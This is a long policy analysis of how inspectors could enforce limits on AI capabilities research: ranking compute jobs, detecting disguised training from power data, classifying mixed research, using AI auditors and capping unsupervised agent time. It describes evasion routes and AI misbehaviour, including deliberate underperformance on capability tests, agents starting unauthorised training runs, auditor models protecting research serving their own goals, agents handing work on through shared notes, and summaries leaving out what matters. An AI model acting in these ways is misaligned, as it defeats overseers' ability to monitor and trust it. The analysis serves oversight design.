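The compute used to develop an innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If this continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Developing such an innovation would use all the compute in the unaudited 1% for a month, so triage would become much more effective. But researchers used more compute partly because they had more of it. Barnett expects that under a strict limit they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of ideas.

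### Testing ideas at scale

A small experiment may produce an idea without showing how valuable it is. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model to measure how much each contributed. Together, these improvements accounted for less than a 10-fold gain.

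The researchers then trained models of different sizes to see which improvements mattered more at larger scale. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to about 77-fold when extrapolated to the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. At 2023 levels of compute, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data together accounted for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct. That share is measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

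An idea like the transformer might therefore look only moderately useful on eight chips. Scher also cites industry researchers who say that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones. So a company has to run larger experiments to find out which ideas to use in its next model, and those experiments are easier for inspectors to find.

The evidence for this is limited. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards, so the big gains are extrapolations. Their study also ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning for reasoning became important. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern could instead exist because researchers kept getting more compute and so developed algorithms suited to large models. If restrictions stopped compute from growing, researchers might look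 for algorithms that work well at small scale, and triage would catch less of their work.

Together, the two studies suggest that triage will miss many ideas when researchers first test them, but has a good chance of catching a company that tries to use them to build a better frontier model. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for new methods. A large run that used an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research, even if inspectors had missed every experiment behind it. A company could still collect small improvements and hold them back until the restrictions ended.

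Some improvements don't need a large training run. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop. Many efficiency improvements perform the same mathematics faster, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. But these tests may need many chips for a short time. Developing ZeRO, one of the nine and a method for training models across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. Inspectors would be more likely to find such tests if they ranked jobs by the largest number of chips in use at once, as well as by chip-hours.

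### Telling training from inference

Inspectors can check some job labels without reading any code, because training and inference use chips differently. In training, the chips run data through the model, work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, and update the parameters. In a large run, thousands of chips do this in step and exchange results after each round, so power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference has no regular cycle because requests arrive at different times and vary in length. According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), an earlier study found that the synchronised peaks of training left only about 3% of power capacity spare, compared with 21% for inference.

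Researchers have tried to detect these differences in several places. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used Nvidia chips' built-in counters, which report power, temperature, memory use and data transfer. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around one chip's power cables. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter measuring the power of an entire data centre.

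| Method | Main result | Against the hardest disguises tested |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% |
| Sensor on one chip's power cables (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an additional test |
| Data-centre power meter, simulated (Kimpson and colleagues) | Detects at least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | Detects at least 87% of runs over a full day |

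The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. The best disguise against the simulated power meter required roughly two to four times as much compute to train a model equally well. Large runs are also harder to hide than small ones, partly because of the traffic between chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several chips at once.

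The built-in counters are convenient, but a company's own software reports their readings, so the company could change them or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on tamper-resistant hardware. Inspectors can trust their own sensor more, but someone has to install and protect it. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their sensor on a single chip, so it is unclear how well it would work across a data centre.

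Even a small error rate produces many false alarms on a large cluster. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified as training about 3% of the half-minute periods in which a chip was doing other work. If 90,000 chips were running inference, that rate would produce about 2,750 false alarms every half-minute. Inspectors would have to combine readings over a longer period or accept a less sensitive detector.

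Telling permitted research from forbidden research is much harder. Training a model to resist manipulation and training it to write better code involve the same operations, and may use the same number of chips for the same length of time. They differ in data and purpose, which a power meter can't measure. Scher notes that classifying chip activity would suit a ban on all new training, but that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce this way. An agent designing a new training algorithm runs inference, just as it would when helping a customer, so a limit on internal inference would have to rely on other records.

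Inspectors could also have the company declare its work in advance, then look for anything different. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current drawn by one chip while it was idle or running inference, and trained a detector on those recordings alone. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

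An alarm from this detector shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector also went off for ordinary scientific computing, and for a training run that discarded every update, so the model learned nothing. Kimpson compares these alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which prompt an investigation but don't prove a violation. If the company secretly trains a model while inspectors make the reference recordings, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any warning. The method would probably suit a data centre that serves customers better than a research cluster, where new kinds of jobs appear all the time.

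### How triage fails

A company can split a forbidden project into jobs that each look too small to matter, and submit them under different names. If inspectors fail to group those jobs together, the project goes unaudited. They might notice the split if many apparently unrelated jobs used the same unusual code or started from the same model. They could test their grouping method by having a cooperative team at the company submit a project in pieces and seeing whether they could regroup the pieces.

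The company's management may not know about the project either. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers have tools to detect agents that misuse large amounts of compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. They suggest compute limits on experiments as one measure. A ranked list of jobs would help both the company and the inspectors find these runs, which might make companies more willing to accept triage.

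False labels are easiest to catch when the real work looks physically different from the declared work, as when a company lists training as inference. When the two look alike, inspectors have to examine the job itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists re-running part of a declared workload as a verification method. If the results don't match the company's records, the declaration was wrong or incomplete. But a match shows only that the company ran the program it declared, which may still be forbidden research under a misleading label.

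Research done within product work is even harder to detect, because the job's label may be accurate. A company might train a model to fix customers' software and find that it has also become better at improving AI systems. Inspectors might see no sign of this until they tested the finished model. Scher suggests testing models for gains in ability that the declared work doesn't explain, but warns that the results could justify only further investigation. Nobody can yet reliably predict how much a given change in training will improve a model.

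Thresholds also go out of date, including the FLOP limits that proposed treaties would place on training runs. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, two years from now a job just below a fixed threshold could achieve what would take nine times as much compute today. The compute needed may fall more slowly for small jobs, since Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved much less at small scale.

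Auditing a fixed percentage of compute doesn't solve this problem, because the unaudited amount grows with the cluster. One per cent of a million-chip cluster is 10,000 chips, ten times as many as in the example. Inspectors would do better to limit the amount of unaudited compute and lower the limit as algorithms improve. If efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 1,000 chips would have to fall to about 110 within two years. Inspectors would then have to audit 99.9% of the compute on a 100,000-chip cluster, and most of the extra audits would be of small jobs.

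## Deciding whether a job is capabilities research

Suppose triage has picked out a job that ran on 2,000 chips for a week. The inspectors have its code, its data and the name of the person who submitted it, and they must decide whether it was capabilities research. The job's size doesn't help. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that compute can be detected and counted, but safety research is harder to tell apart from capabilities research, and genuine safety research can also make models more capable.

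### Where proposals draw the line

AI Frontiers doesn't define capabilities research, but two other proposals do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty that would restrict new training methods for general-purpose AI if they "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. The treaty would also cover research on better AI chips and on training models across scattered sites. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

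Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, define capabilities research much more broadly in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They count any job that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with compute labelled as something else.

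The wide definition suits Larsen and Dean's proposal because they would cap capabilities research instead of banning it. If inspectors wrongly count a safety project as capabilities research, the company loses some of its allowance, whereas under a ban the project would be illegal. But a cap also gives companies a reason to argue about borderline jobs. If the cap is 15% of a company's compute, a company that mislabels another 5% can do a third more capabilities research than the rule allows.

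Someone has to interpret words like "significantly". The draft treaty assigns this to a standing body, which would answer researchers' questions and update the definition as AI changes. The body would also sort restricted research into controlled research, which researchers may pursue under monitoring, and banned research. Scher and colleagues compare the body to the American officials who decide from day to day which nuclear information the law keeps secret.

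### Four possible tests

Inspectors could start with the **stated purpose** of the job, comparing the project plan with the team's messages and its instructions to agents. A mismatch is useful evidence of deliberate cheating, but many teams honestly have two purposes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, predicts that most research will mix safety and capabilities, and that regulators will struggle to separate them because companies know much more about the work. A team can also be wrong about what its work will do. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human preferences to make models follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots far more useful.

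Inspectors could instead look at the **method**. A new learning algorithm or model design is visible in the code, whatever the team says it was for. But inspectors would miss a company that builds a better model using old methods and better data, and they would count a new way of training models to refuse dangerous requests as capabilities research.

The **measured effect** on the model is closest to what the restrictions are meant to control. Inspectors would test the model before and after the job, so they would have a result only once the job had finished. Many research jobs also don't produce a better model. A trial on a small model, for example, produces knowledge that may improve a different training run months later.

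Inspectors can check the **kind of training data** before training starts. AI Frontiers argues that they could see directly whether a dataset targets coding, computer use or medical diagnosis, and permit only certain subjects. However, skills carry over from one subject to another. AI Frontiers' examples of permitted subjects also include formally verified code (programs with a mathematical proof that they work). Exempting it looks risky, since programming is a large part of what automated researchers do.

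### Six hard cases

The table applies each test separately to six jobs.

| Job | Stated purpose | Method | Measured effect | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chip code | Forbidden if the aim is cheaper training | No new way of learning, so allowed | Same answers at lower cost | None to check |
| Coding environment for post-training | Allowed if it is for customers | Standard, so allowed | Forbidden if coding improves | Coding, so forbidden |
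| Synthetic data | Depends on the planned use | Ordinary inference, so allowed | None until someone trains on it | Depends on the subject |
| Interpretability tool that also speeds up training | Safety, so allowed | Unclear | None until someone uses it in training | None to check |
| Adversarial robustness training | Safety, so allowed | Allowed unless the method is new | Allowed if other abilities barely change | Attacks on the model, so allowed |
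| Medical model | Medicine, so allowed | Usually standard, so allowed | Depends on gains outside medicine | Medicine, so allowed |

**Faster chip code** leaves the model's answers unchanged, so an inspector who looked only at test scores would miss it. It should still count as capabilities research, because it makes AI cheaper to train or run. But the same code often makes services for customers cheaper too. A regulator could allow it only on chips that serve customers, though inspectors would then have to make sure nobody copied it to the research cluster.

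**A coding environment** is a set of automatically scored programming tasks that a model practises on during post-training. A model that programs better is also better at AI research, so training on this environment should count under any rule meant to restrict automated research, even if the company truthfully says it built the environment for customers. A narrower environment, such as one that teaches a model to translate old banking software, is harder to classify. Inspectors would learn more from testing the model on AI research tasks afterwards than from looking at the subject of the data.

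**Synthetic data** is training material that a model has generated. Whether generating it is capabilities research depends on how it is used. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to log whether a job's output feeds into training, and they would also track customer conversations that the company later trains on. The AI Futures Project adds that a company could pay an outside firm to generate the data and send it back, so it proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data. It also warns that a company could stockpile data during a pause and train on it later.

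**Interpretability** researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Suppose a team builds a tool to find the parts of a model involved in deception, and the tool also reveals that a tenth of the model does almost nothing. Leaving out that tenth would make the next model cheaper to train. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, the whole project would count against the cap. Under a ban, it would make more sense to let the team keep the tool but forbid the company to use the finding in training. The draft treaty's controlled category and its system for reporting accidental discoveries would both suit this. Inspectors would then have to check whether later training runs used the finding.

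**Adversarial robustness training** exposes a model to attempts to trick it and rewards it for resisting them. Of the six, it has the strongest case for being permitted, but it may also make an agent more useful for automated research without making it more intelligent. A company can leave an agent alone for longer if it ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

A medical training job is easy to classify if the model only reads chest scans, but harder if a company trains its best general model to reason through thousands of difficult diagnoses, because that model may also get better at reasoning about other subjects. Both jobs would have medical labels and medical data, so inspectors would need to test the model on subjects other than medicine.

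### Limits on post-training

AI Frontiers suggests permitting post-training that improves specific safety measures, such as adversarial robustness, as long as it doesn't greatly increase capabilities. Inspectors would measure how much more capable and efficient the model had become. If the gain was too large, they could forbid the company to deploy the model or to use the kinds of training environments that produced the gain.

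This is a sensible rule for mixed research because inspectors don't have to determine what the team intended. But it depends on safety tests that measure something other than general ability, and many don't. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, for dozens of models, and then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks.

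Scores on safety benchmarks often rose with general capability. For chat models, the correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, two tests commonly used to measure alignment with human preferences. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another by 67.5% on average, so these two tests were about as closely tied to general ability as an ordinary capability test. A company could train a larger model, see its alignment scores rise and present this as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

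Newer studies suggest that the problem depends on which test inspectors choose. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a widely used ranking of general ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied four safety benchmarks for agents and found that the scoring method also matters. On one benchmark, R-Judge, the correlation with general knowledge was 0.71 when the score covered both safe and unsafe examples, but 0.16 when it counted only how often models correctly recognised safe ones.

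Safety tests also give conflicting results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label usually ranked models similarly. Safety tests with the same label, whether refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, often didn't, and some pairs gave nearly unrelated or opposite rankings. Safety has many aspects, so these differences don't make the tests bad, but a company free to choose its own test could probably find one on which its model had improved. The regulator should therefore choose the tests and the scoring before the job starts, and keep some of the questions secret.

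Harmful compliance may be one of the easier things to measure. Wang and colleagues compared how well 19 models avoided carrying out harmful tasks as agents with how well they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The two still correlated at 0.72 after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge, but with so few models, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. In the same study, an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks across seven models disappeared when the researchers looked at 18.

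Inspectors can't tell whether a project is capabilities research from a benchmark's correlation with capability, even if the benchmark is good. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation, by Ren and colleagues' measure, is below a set limit. But that measure describes how benchmark scores vary with capability across many models, and a single project changes only one or a few. A project could improve a safety score that usually rises with capability and leave capability unchanged, just as someone can lose weight without getting shorter even though taller people tend to weigh more. Inspectors need to measure safety and capability directly, before and after the work.

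Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as a "large" gain. If repeated tests of an unchanged model typically differ by one point, inspectors can't enforce a one-point limit with a single test. Averaging 16 tests would reduce that random error to about a quarter of a point. A company could also spread a gain over several jobs. Suppose the limit is two points per job on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Four jobs that each add 1.9 points would add 7.6 points in total, more than the seven that Cunningham and colleagues associate with a tripling of algorithmic efficiency. Inspectors should therefore compare each new model with both the previous version and the model the company had when restrictions began.

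The hardest problem is deliberate underperformance, because under this rule companies would want their models to score low on capability tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show that a model has an ability but can't establish an upper limit on what it can do. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks and having AI auditors look for signs that the company had taught it to fail. Scher is less confident about testing in general, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

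### Publishing the research instead

The AI Futures Project would prefer to avoid having to distinguish capabilities research from safety research. It proposes that companies use a minimum share of their compute for safety research and publish the results and nearly all of the code. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would be funding work that its competitors could also use for free. Auditors would mostly have to check that the company had published everything required. The minimum would start at about 5% of compute, which would be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities research. It might later rise to 25%.

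This removes much of the incentive to cheat, but it makes some safety research less useful. Companies wouldn't want to publish their production code, so their safety teams might have to study models unlike the ones people use. Publication could also spread the discoveries that restrictions are meant to prevent, which would be a bigger problem under a ban than under a cap.

As an alternative, the AI Futures Project suggests that auditors estimate how much a company would gain from using the capability insights in its safety research, and adjust the minimum accordingly. Gan's simulations support measuring these side effects early. In the simulations, a regulator lost little by committing to a fixed division of compute before knowing how well safety research worked, unless that research also advanced capabilities. In that case, the size of the side effect changed which rules the regulator could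 adopt without losing much.

### How an audit would proceed

The table lists six kinds of evidence that inspectors can gather about a job. Scher describes all six, but the judgements about readiness are partly inferences from the obstacles he lists.

| Step | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research plans registered in advance | What the team said it would do | Effects that nobody predicted | Needs reviewers and clear rules, but little new technology |
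| Automated code review | New methods, or code that doesn't match the plan | Code withheld from the reviewer | Similar tools already look for bugs |
| Review of large training runs | Methods that weren't in use before restrictions | Ideas tested only in small jobs | Needs a list of known methods |
| Checks on internal inference | Agents planning experiments or writing research code | Disguised requests | Filters exist, but proof of full coverage doesn't |
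| Interviews | Contradictions, and the reasons for a decision | Rehearsed answers | Could start now |
| Tests for unexplained gains | That something has improved the model | Which job was responsible | Useful only as a reason to investigate |

**Registering research plans** mainly prevents accidental violations. It also makes violations harder to excuse, because if a company is later found to have done forbidden research, either the reviewers misjudged the plan or the company departed from it. Universities already review experiments on people in advance, but these reviews are slow. A researcher who runs dozens of small AI experiments a week can't wait a month for each approval, so inspectors would probably have to approve whole projects and use software to check that individual jobs stay within them.

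**Automated code review** could then compare each job with its approved plan. Scher considers it one of the best ways to monitor declared companies, along with checks on inference. Companies already use AI tools to find bugs and security flaws in code. Finding forbidden research is harder because the reviewer has to work out what a change is for, as well as whether it works.

To review large training runs, inspectors need to know which methods existed before the restrictions began. Under the draft treaty, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and could use only approved methods, while larger runs would be illegal. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so unless inspectors record each company's methods on the first day of restrictions, a company can later claim that it already had a newly discovered method.

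**Checks on internal inference** matter more as agents do more of the research. Inspectors would run filters over the instructions models receive, the tools they use and the answers they give. When Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty in 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to advance AI much just by running. That is less reassuring now that Anthropic's systems complete a quarter of the company's research and engineering work with only high-level supervision.

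In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that once a model can automate AI research, governments have to monitor inference as well as training. Monitoring inference is much harder, because a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Scher thinks companies could easily add AI research to the uses their filters already look for, but would find it very difficult to prove to outsiders that the filters cover everything.

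**Interviews** can help when inspectors can't classify a job from its code. An inspector could ask the interpretability team when it noticed the shortcut and whom it told, then compare the answers with the team's messages. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. But inspectors will learn less from interviews as AI systems do more of the work, because an engineer may not know why an agent chose an experiment.

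In **tests for unexplained gains**, inspectors start with a model that has improved more than its declared training seems to explain, then work backward to find the job responsible. They might find a forbidden project that every earlier check missed, but only if they had access to the model.

### What false alarms would cost

Suppose inspectors use automated review to screen 10,000 jobs in a month, and 5% of them are forbidden. If the system flags 90% of the forbidden jobs and 5% of the permitted ones, it will flag 450 of the 500 forbidden jobs and 475 of the 9,500 permitted ones. More than half of its flags will be wrong, and it will miss 50 forbidden jobs.

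The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and varies the other two assumptions.

| Share of jobs forbidden | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 5% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 45 | About 498 | 8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 45 | About 100 | 31% |

If restrictions work and companies do less forbidden research, a larger share of the flags will be wrong. Inspectors might then dismiss them, which would help the few companies still cheating. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would improve the flags' reliability much more than raising the detection rate from 90% to 100%.

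The inspectors would need a large staff to follow up on these flags. If each of the month's 925 flags in the original example took one working day to investigate, they would need about 44 people. A team of 13 would take more than three months. If an hour per flag were enough to dismiss the obvious mistakes, six people could do that initial check.

A second review would also make the results more accurate. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would uphold 405 of the correct flags and only about 24 of the mistaken ones, but it would raise missed violations from 50 to 95. In practice, the mistakes wouldn't be independent, because an interpretability project that confuses the first reviewer will probably confuse the second.

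Most mistaken flags would therefore be on mixed research, including much of the safety work that a slowdown is meant to encourage. If every flag stopped a project for weeks, researchers might avoid useful safety topics that resemble capabilities research. It would be fairer to let most small jobs continue but bar the company from using the results until inspectors decide. Very large training runs would be an exception, because finishing one could itself create a dangerous model.

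Companies would also need a way to appeal to someone other than the inspector who made the decision. If they appealed all 429 decisions that survived the second review, a panel hearing ten cases a day would need about two months for one month's appeals. Ruling on whole projects would reduce the number of cases. Publishing the reasoning, without the trade secrets, would help researchers predict how the panel would treat similar work.

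All of these numbers depend on inspectors knowing which jobs are capabilities research. Before using an automated system, a regulator should give several experts the same sample of real jobs and see how often they agree. If they disagree about one job in ten, it makes little sense to say the system has a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Auditing with AI

AI auditors could read the code, data and messages for all 10,000 jobs, whereas 13 people examining one job a day each could cover about 270 a month. The AI Futures Project notes that AI auditors could also protect trade secrets better than people can, because inspectors can shut the AIs down and wipe their memories afterwards.

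Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the errors to expect. In R-Judge, models read records of agents' actions and decide which were unsafe, which is similar to an auditor's work. The most accurate of the 18 models they compared, DeepSeek-V3, cleared 86% of the safe records, and its overall score implies it caught about 84% of the unsafe ones. At those rates, it would flag 420 of the 500 forbidden jobs in the example, along with 1,330 permitted ones. OpenAI's o3-mini raised far fewer false alarms but caught only about 55% of unsafe records, so it would flag 275 forbidden jobs and 285 permitted ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should do better. However, capabilities research may also be harder to recognise than unsafe behaviour.

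A single accuracy figure can hide these differences. A program that called every record unsafe would get 0.69 on R-Judge's main score, higher than five of the 21 real models tested. A regulator choosing an AI auditor should check its detection rate and false-alarm rate separately, on a sample with a realistic share of forbidden jobs.

An AI auditor can also repeat one mistake across thousands of similar jobs, and a company that learns how the auditor reasons can write code and comments to mislead it.

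The company's own model has further weaknesses as an auditor, although AI Frontiers would let inspectors use it. The company could train the model to overlook certain methods, or change its instructions without telling the inspectors. The model may also have written the code it is reviewing, and could miss a problem that it missed while writing it. If the model has goals of its own, it might protect research that serves them.

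Inspectors would do better to run an outside model on their own hardware. A rival company's model may be the most capable option, but the audited company will worry that its secrets could leak. An open model, which inspectors can download and run themselves, avoids that problem but may be months behind the systems it has to audit. Inspectors could use two models from different developers and have people examine the jobs on which the models disagree. The models may have learned from much of the same data and share some blind spots, so people would also need to check a random sample of the jobs that both models cleared.

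## Limiting how long agents work alone and how much compute they use

Inspectors usually audit a job after it has finished, and by then agents may have built other work on it. AI Frontiers therefore suggests limiting how long agents may work without human review. An agent that reached the limit would stop until someone had reviewed its work and renewed its task. This would limit how long an error, or a project nobody wanted, could grow before a person had a chance to notice it.

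The commentary spends one clause on this idea. It names no unit for the limit and cites no trial of one.

### What to count

Clock time is the easiest unit to check, because ordinary logs record when a session starts and ends. But it doesn't measure how much work an agent does. A model that writes 50 tokens a second without pausing would produce 720,000 tokens in four hours, or about a day and a half of research at the 500,000 tokens per researcher-day that Chan and colleagues use. If its successor writes 500 tokens a second, it would do about 14 days of research in the same four hours, so the same time limit would allow ten times as much work between reviews.

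A token limit avoids this problem but has others. Chan and colleagues' figure is so uncertain that 500,000 tokens might represent anywhere from a tenth of a day to ten days of research. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work.

| Unit | How to measure it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Session logs | Faster models do more in the same time |
| Tokens | Records from the software that runs the model | Models may get more done per token, and long experiments use hardly any |
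| Number of actions | The agent's log of commands | One command can launch a thousand experiments |
| Human-equivalent length of task | Timing experts on similar tasks | Few measurements exist for long tasks |

Human-equivalent length, the time a person would need to do the same work, most closely tracks how much work accumulates before a person looks at it, which is what matters. But it is also the hardest unit to measure, and inspectors would need an estimate for every new task. A more practical rule would combine several units, requiring an agent to stop after, for example, four hours, 500,000 tokens or a set number of chip-hours of experiments, whichever came first. The regulator would still have to revise these limits as models improved.

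### Run time and time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human-equivalent hours, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often mistake the time horizon for the time an agent can work alone. An agent that works five times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in eight hours, so a four-hour limit would interrupt it once.

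METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If this growth of about tenfold a year continued, agents could complete tasks that take a person 400 hours by late 2027. An agent working at five times human speed would need 80 hours for such a task, and a four-hour limit would interrupt it 19 times.

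If the limit is a fixed amount of clock time, faster agents can do more work before they reach it, and agents on longer tasks are interrupted more often. Companies would probably press regulators to raise it. But a limit that rose in step with the time horizon would let ten times as much unreviewed work build up each year. A longer time horizon also doesn't show that an agent is safe to leave alone. Agents still fail about half the time on tasks as long as their time horizon, and a more capable agent can do more damage when something goes wrong.

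The trend in time horizons is more certain than their current length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

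Errors of that size are plausible because METR had little data on long tasks. As of January, METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) noted that none of its roughly 230 tasks took more than 30 hours, and that the choice of tasks alone often made the results uncertain by a factor of two either way. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update adds longer tasks, but its full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

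Human hours are also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator that doubled a limit set in human hours couldn't assume it had allowed tasks that were twice as difficult.

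In METR's newest tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This suggests that reviewers should focus on whether the agent is still working on the right problem, since software can check whether code runs.

### How many reviews a limit creates

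A company that ran 1,000 agents around the clock under a four-hour limit would need up to 6,000 reviews a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours, enough to fill eight-hour shifts for 125 people working without a break. Covering weekends as well would take about 175 reviewers working five days a week. Cutting each review to one minute would reduce the number on duty each day from 125 to 13.

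The table gives the number of people on duty each day for 1,000 agents, under different limits and lengths of review.

| Limit | Reviews a day | One-minute reviews | Ten-minute reviews | One-hour reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24,000 | 50 | 500 | 3,000 |
| 4 hours | 6,000 | 13 | 125 | 750 |
| 24 hours | 1,000 | 2 | 21 | 125 |

One minute is far too short to review a four-hour session. If agents work five times as fast as people, each session produces as much work as a person does in 20 hours. At the pace assumed earlier for a company's staff, 48 minutes per researcher-day, checking that work would take two hours. In one minute, a reviewer can do little more than read the agent's own summary and approve it. Those summaries can leave out what matters, as GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did in Epoch AI's test.

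The same 125 people could review every agent for an hour once a day instead of ten minutes every four hours. Longer reviews would probably catch more flawed research, because the reviewer has to understand the work. But a longer gap between reviews gives an agent more time to do something dangerous. In the July incident, dozens of agents joined in within a few hours, so even a four-hour limit might have been too long. Automatic monitors would have to deal with fast-moving incidents, while people judged the research.

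AI Frontiers offers no data on how the number or seriousness of errors changes with the length of unsupervised work. METR's time horizons can't fill this gap, because they measure whether an agent completes a task, not how much harm builds up between reviews. A four-hour limit is therefore only an example until it has been tested. A regulator could test different limits by giving several groups of agents the same project, planting the same faults, and having people review the work every hour, every four hours or every day. It could then compare how many faults survived and how much work reviewers had to throw away.

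### Chained sessions and parallel agents

A time limit on each agent doesn't limit the total work done on a project. An agent with a four-hour limit can save its code along with notes on what it tried and what to do next, and a second agent can continue from there. Ten such sessions add up to 40 hours of work, and if each reviewer sees only one session, nobody has reviewed the whole project. A company can also run a hundred agents in parallel for four hours, which adds up to 400 agent-hours of work before anyone looks at it.

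Some projects are easier to divide than others. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could share them. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, since each fix can reveal problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Good notes preserve some of that knowledge, so a short time limit would slow this kind of work but probably wouldn't stop it.

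Agents can also pass work on without the company's help. In the July incident, restarting every agent after four hours might not have ended the attack, because new agents could have found the old messages and carried on.

To prevent this, a rule has to count the combined work of every agent on a project since a person last reviewed it. Larsen and Dean propose recording which agent started each research job and which other jobs or agents that job started in turn. Inspectors could use these links to reconstruct how the work spread. The links might miss agents that communicated only through a shared file, so inspectors would also need to know which notes, code and data each agent had read.

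Counting by project would also make reviews more useful. Suppose the 1,000 agents worked in 20 teams of 50, and each team had to stop after 200 agent-hours. Each team would still stop every four hours, but people would do 120 reviews a day instead of 6,000. With the same 1,000 hours of reviewing, they could spend more than eight hours on each review. Several people would have to share each review so the team wasn't idle for a whole day. Companies would also have a reason to present one project as several, much as they could split a large job to avoid triage.

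### A ceiling on internal inference

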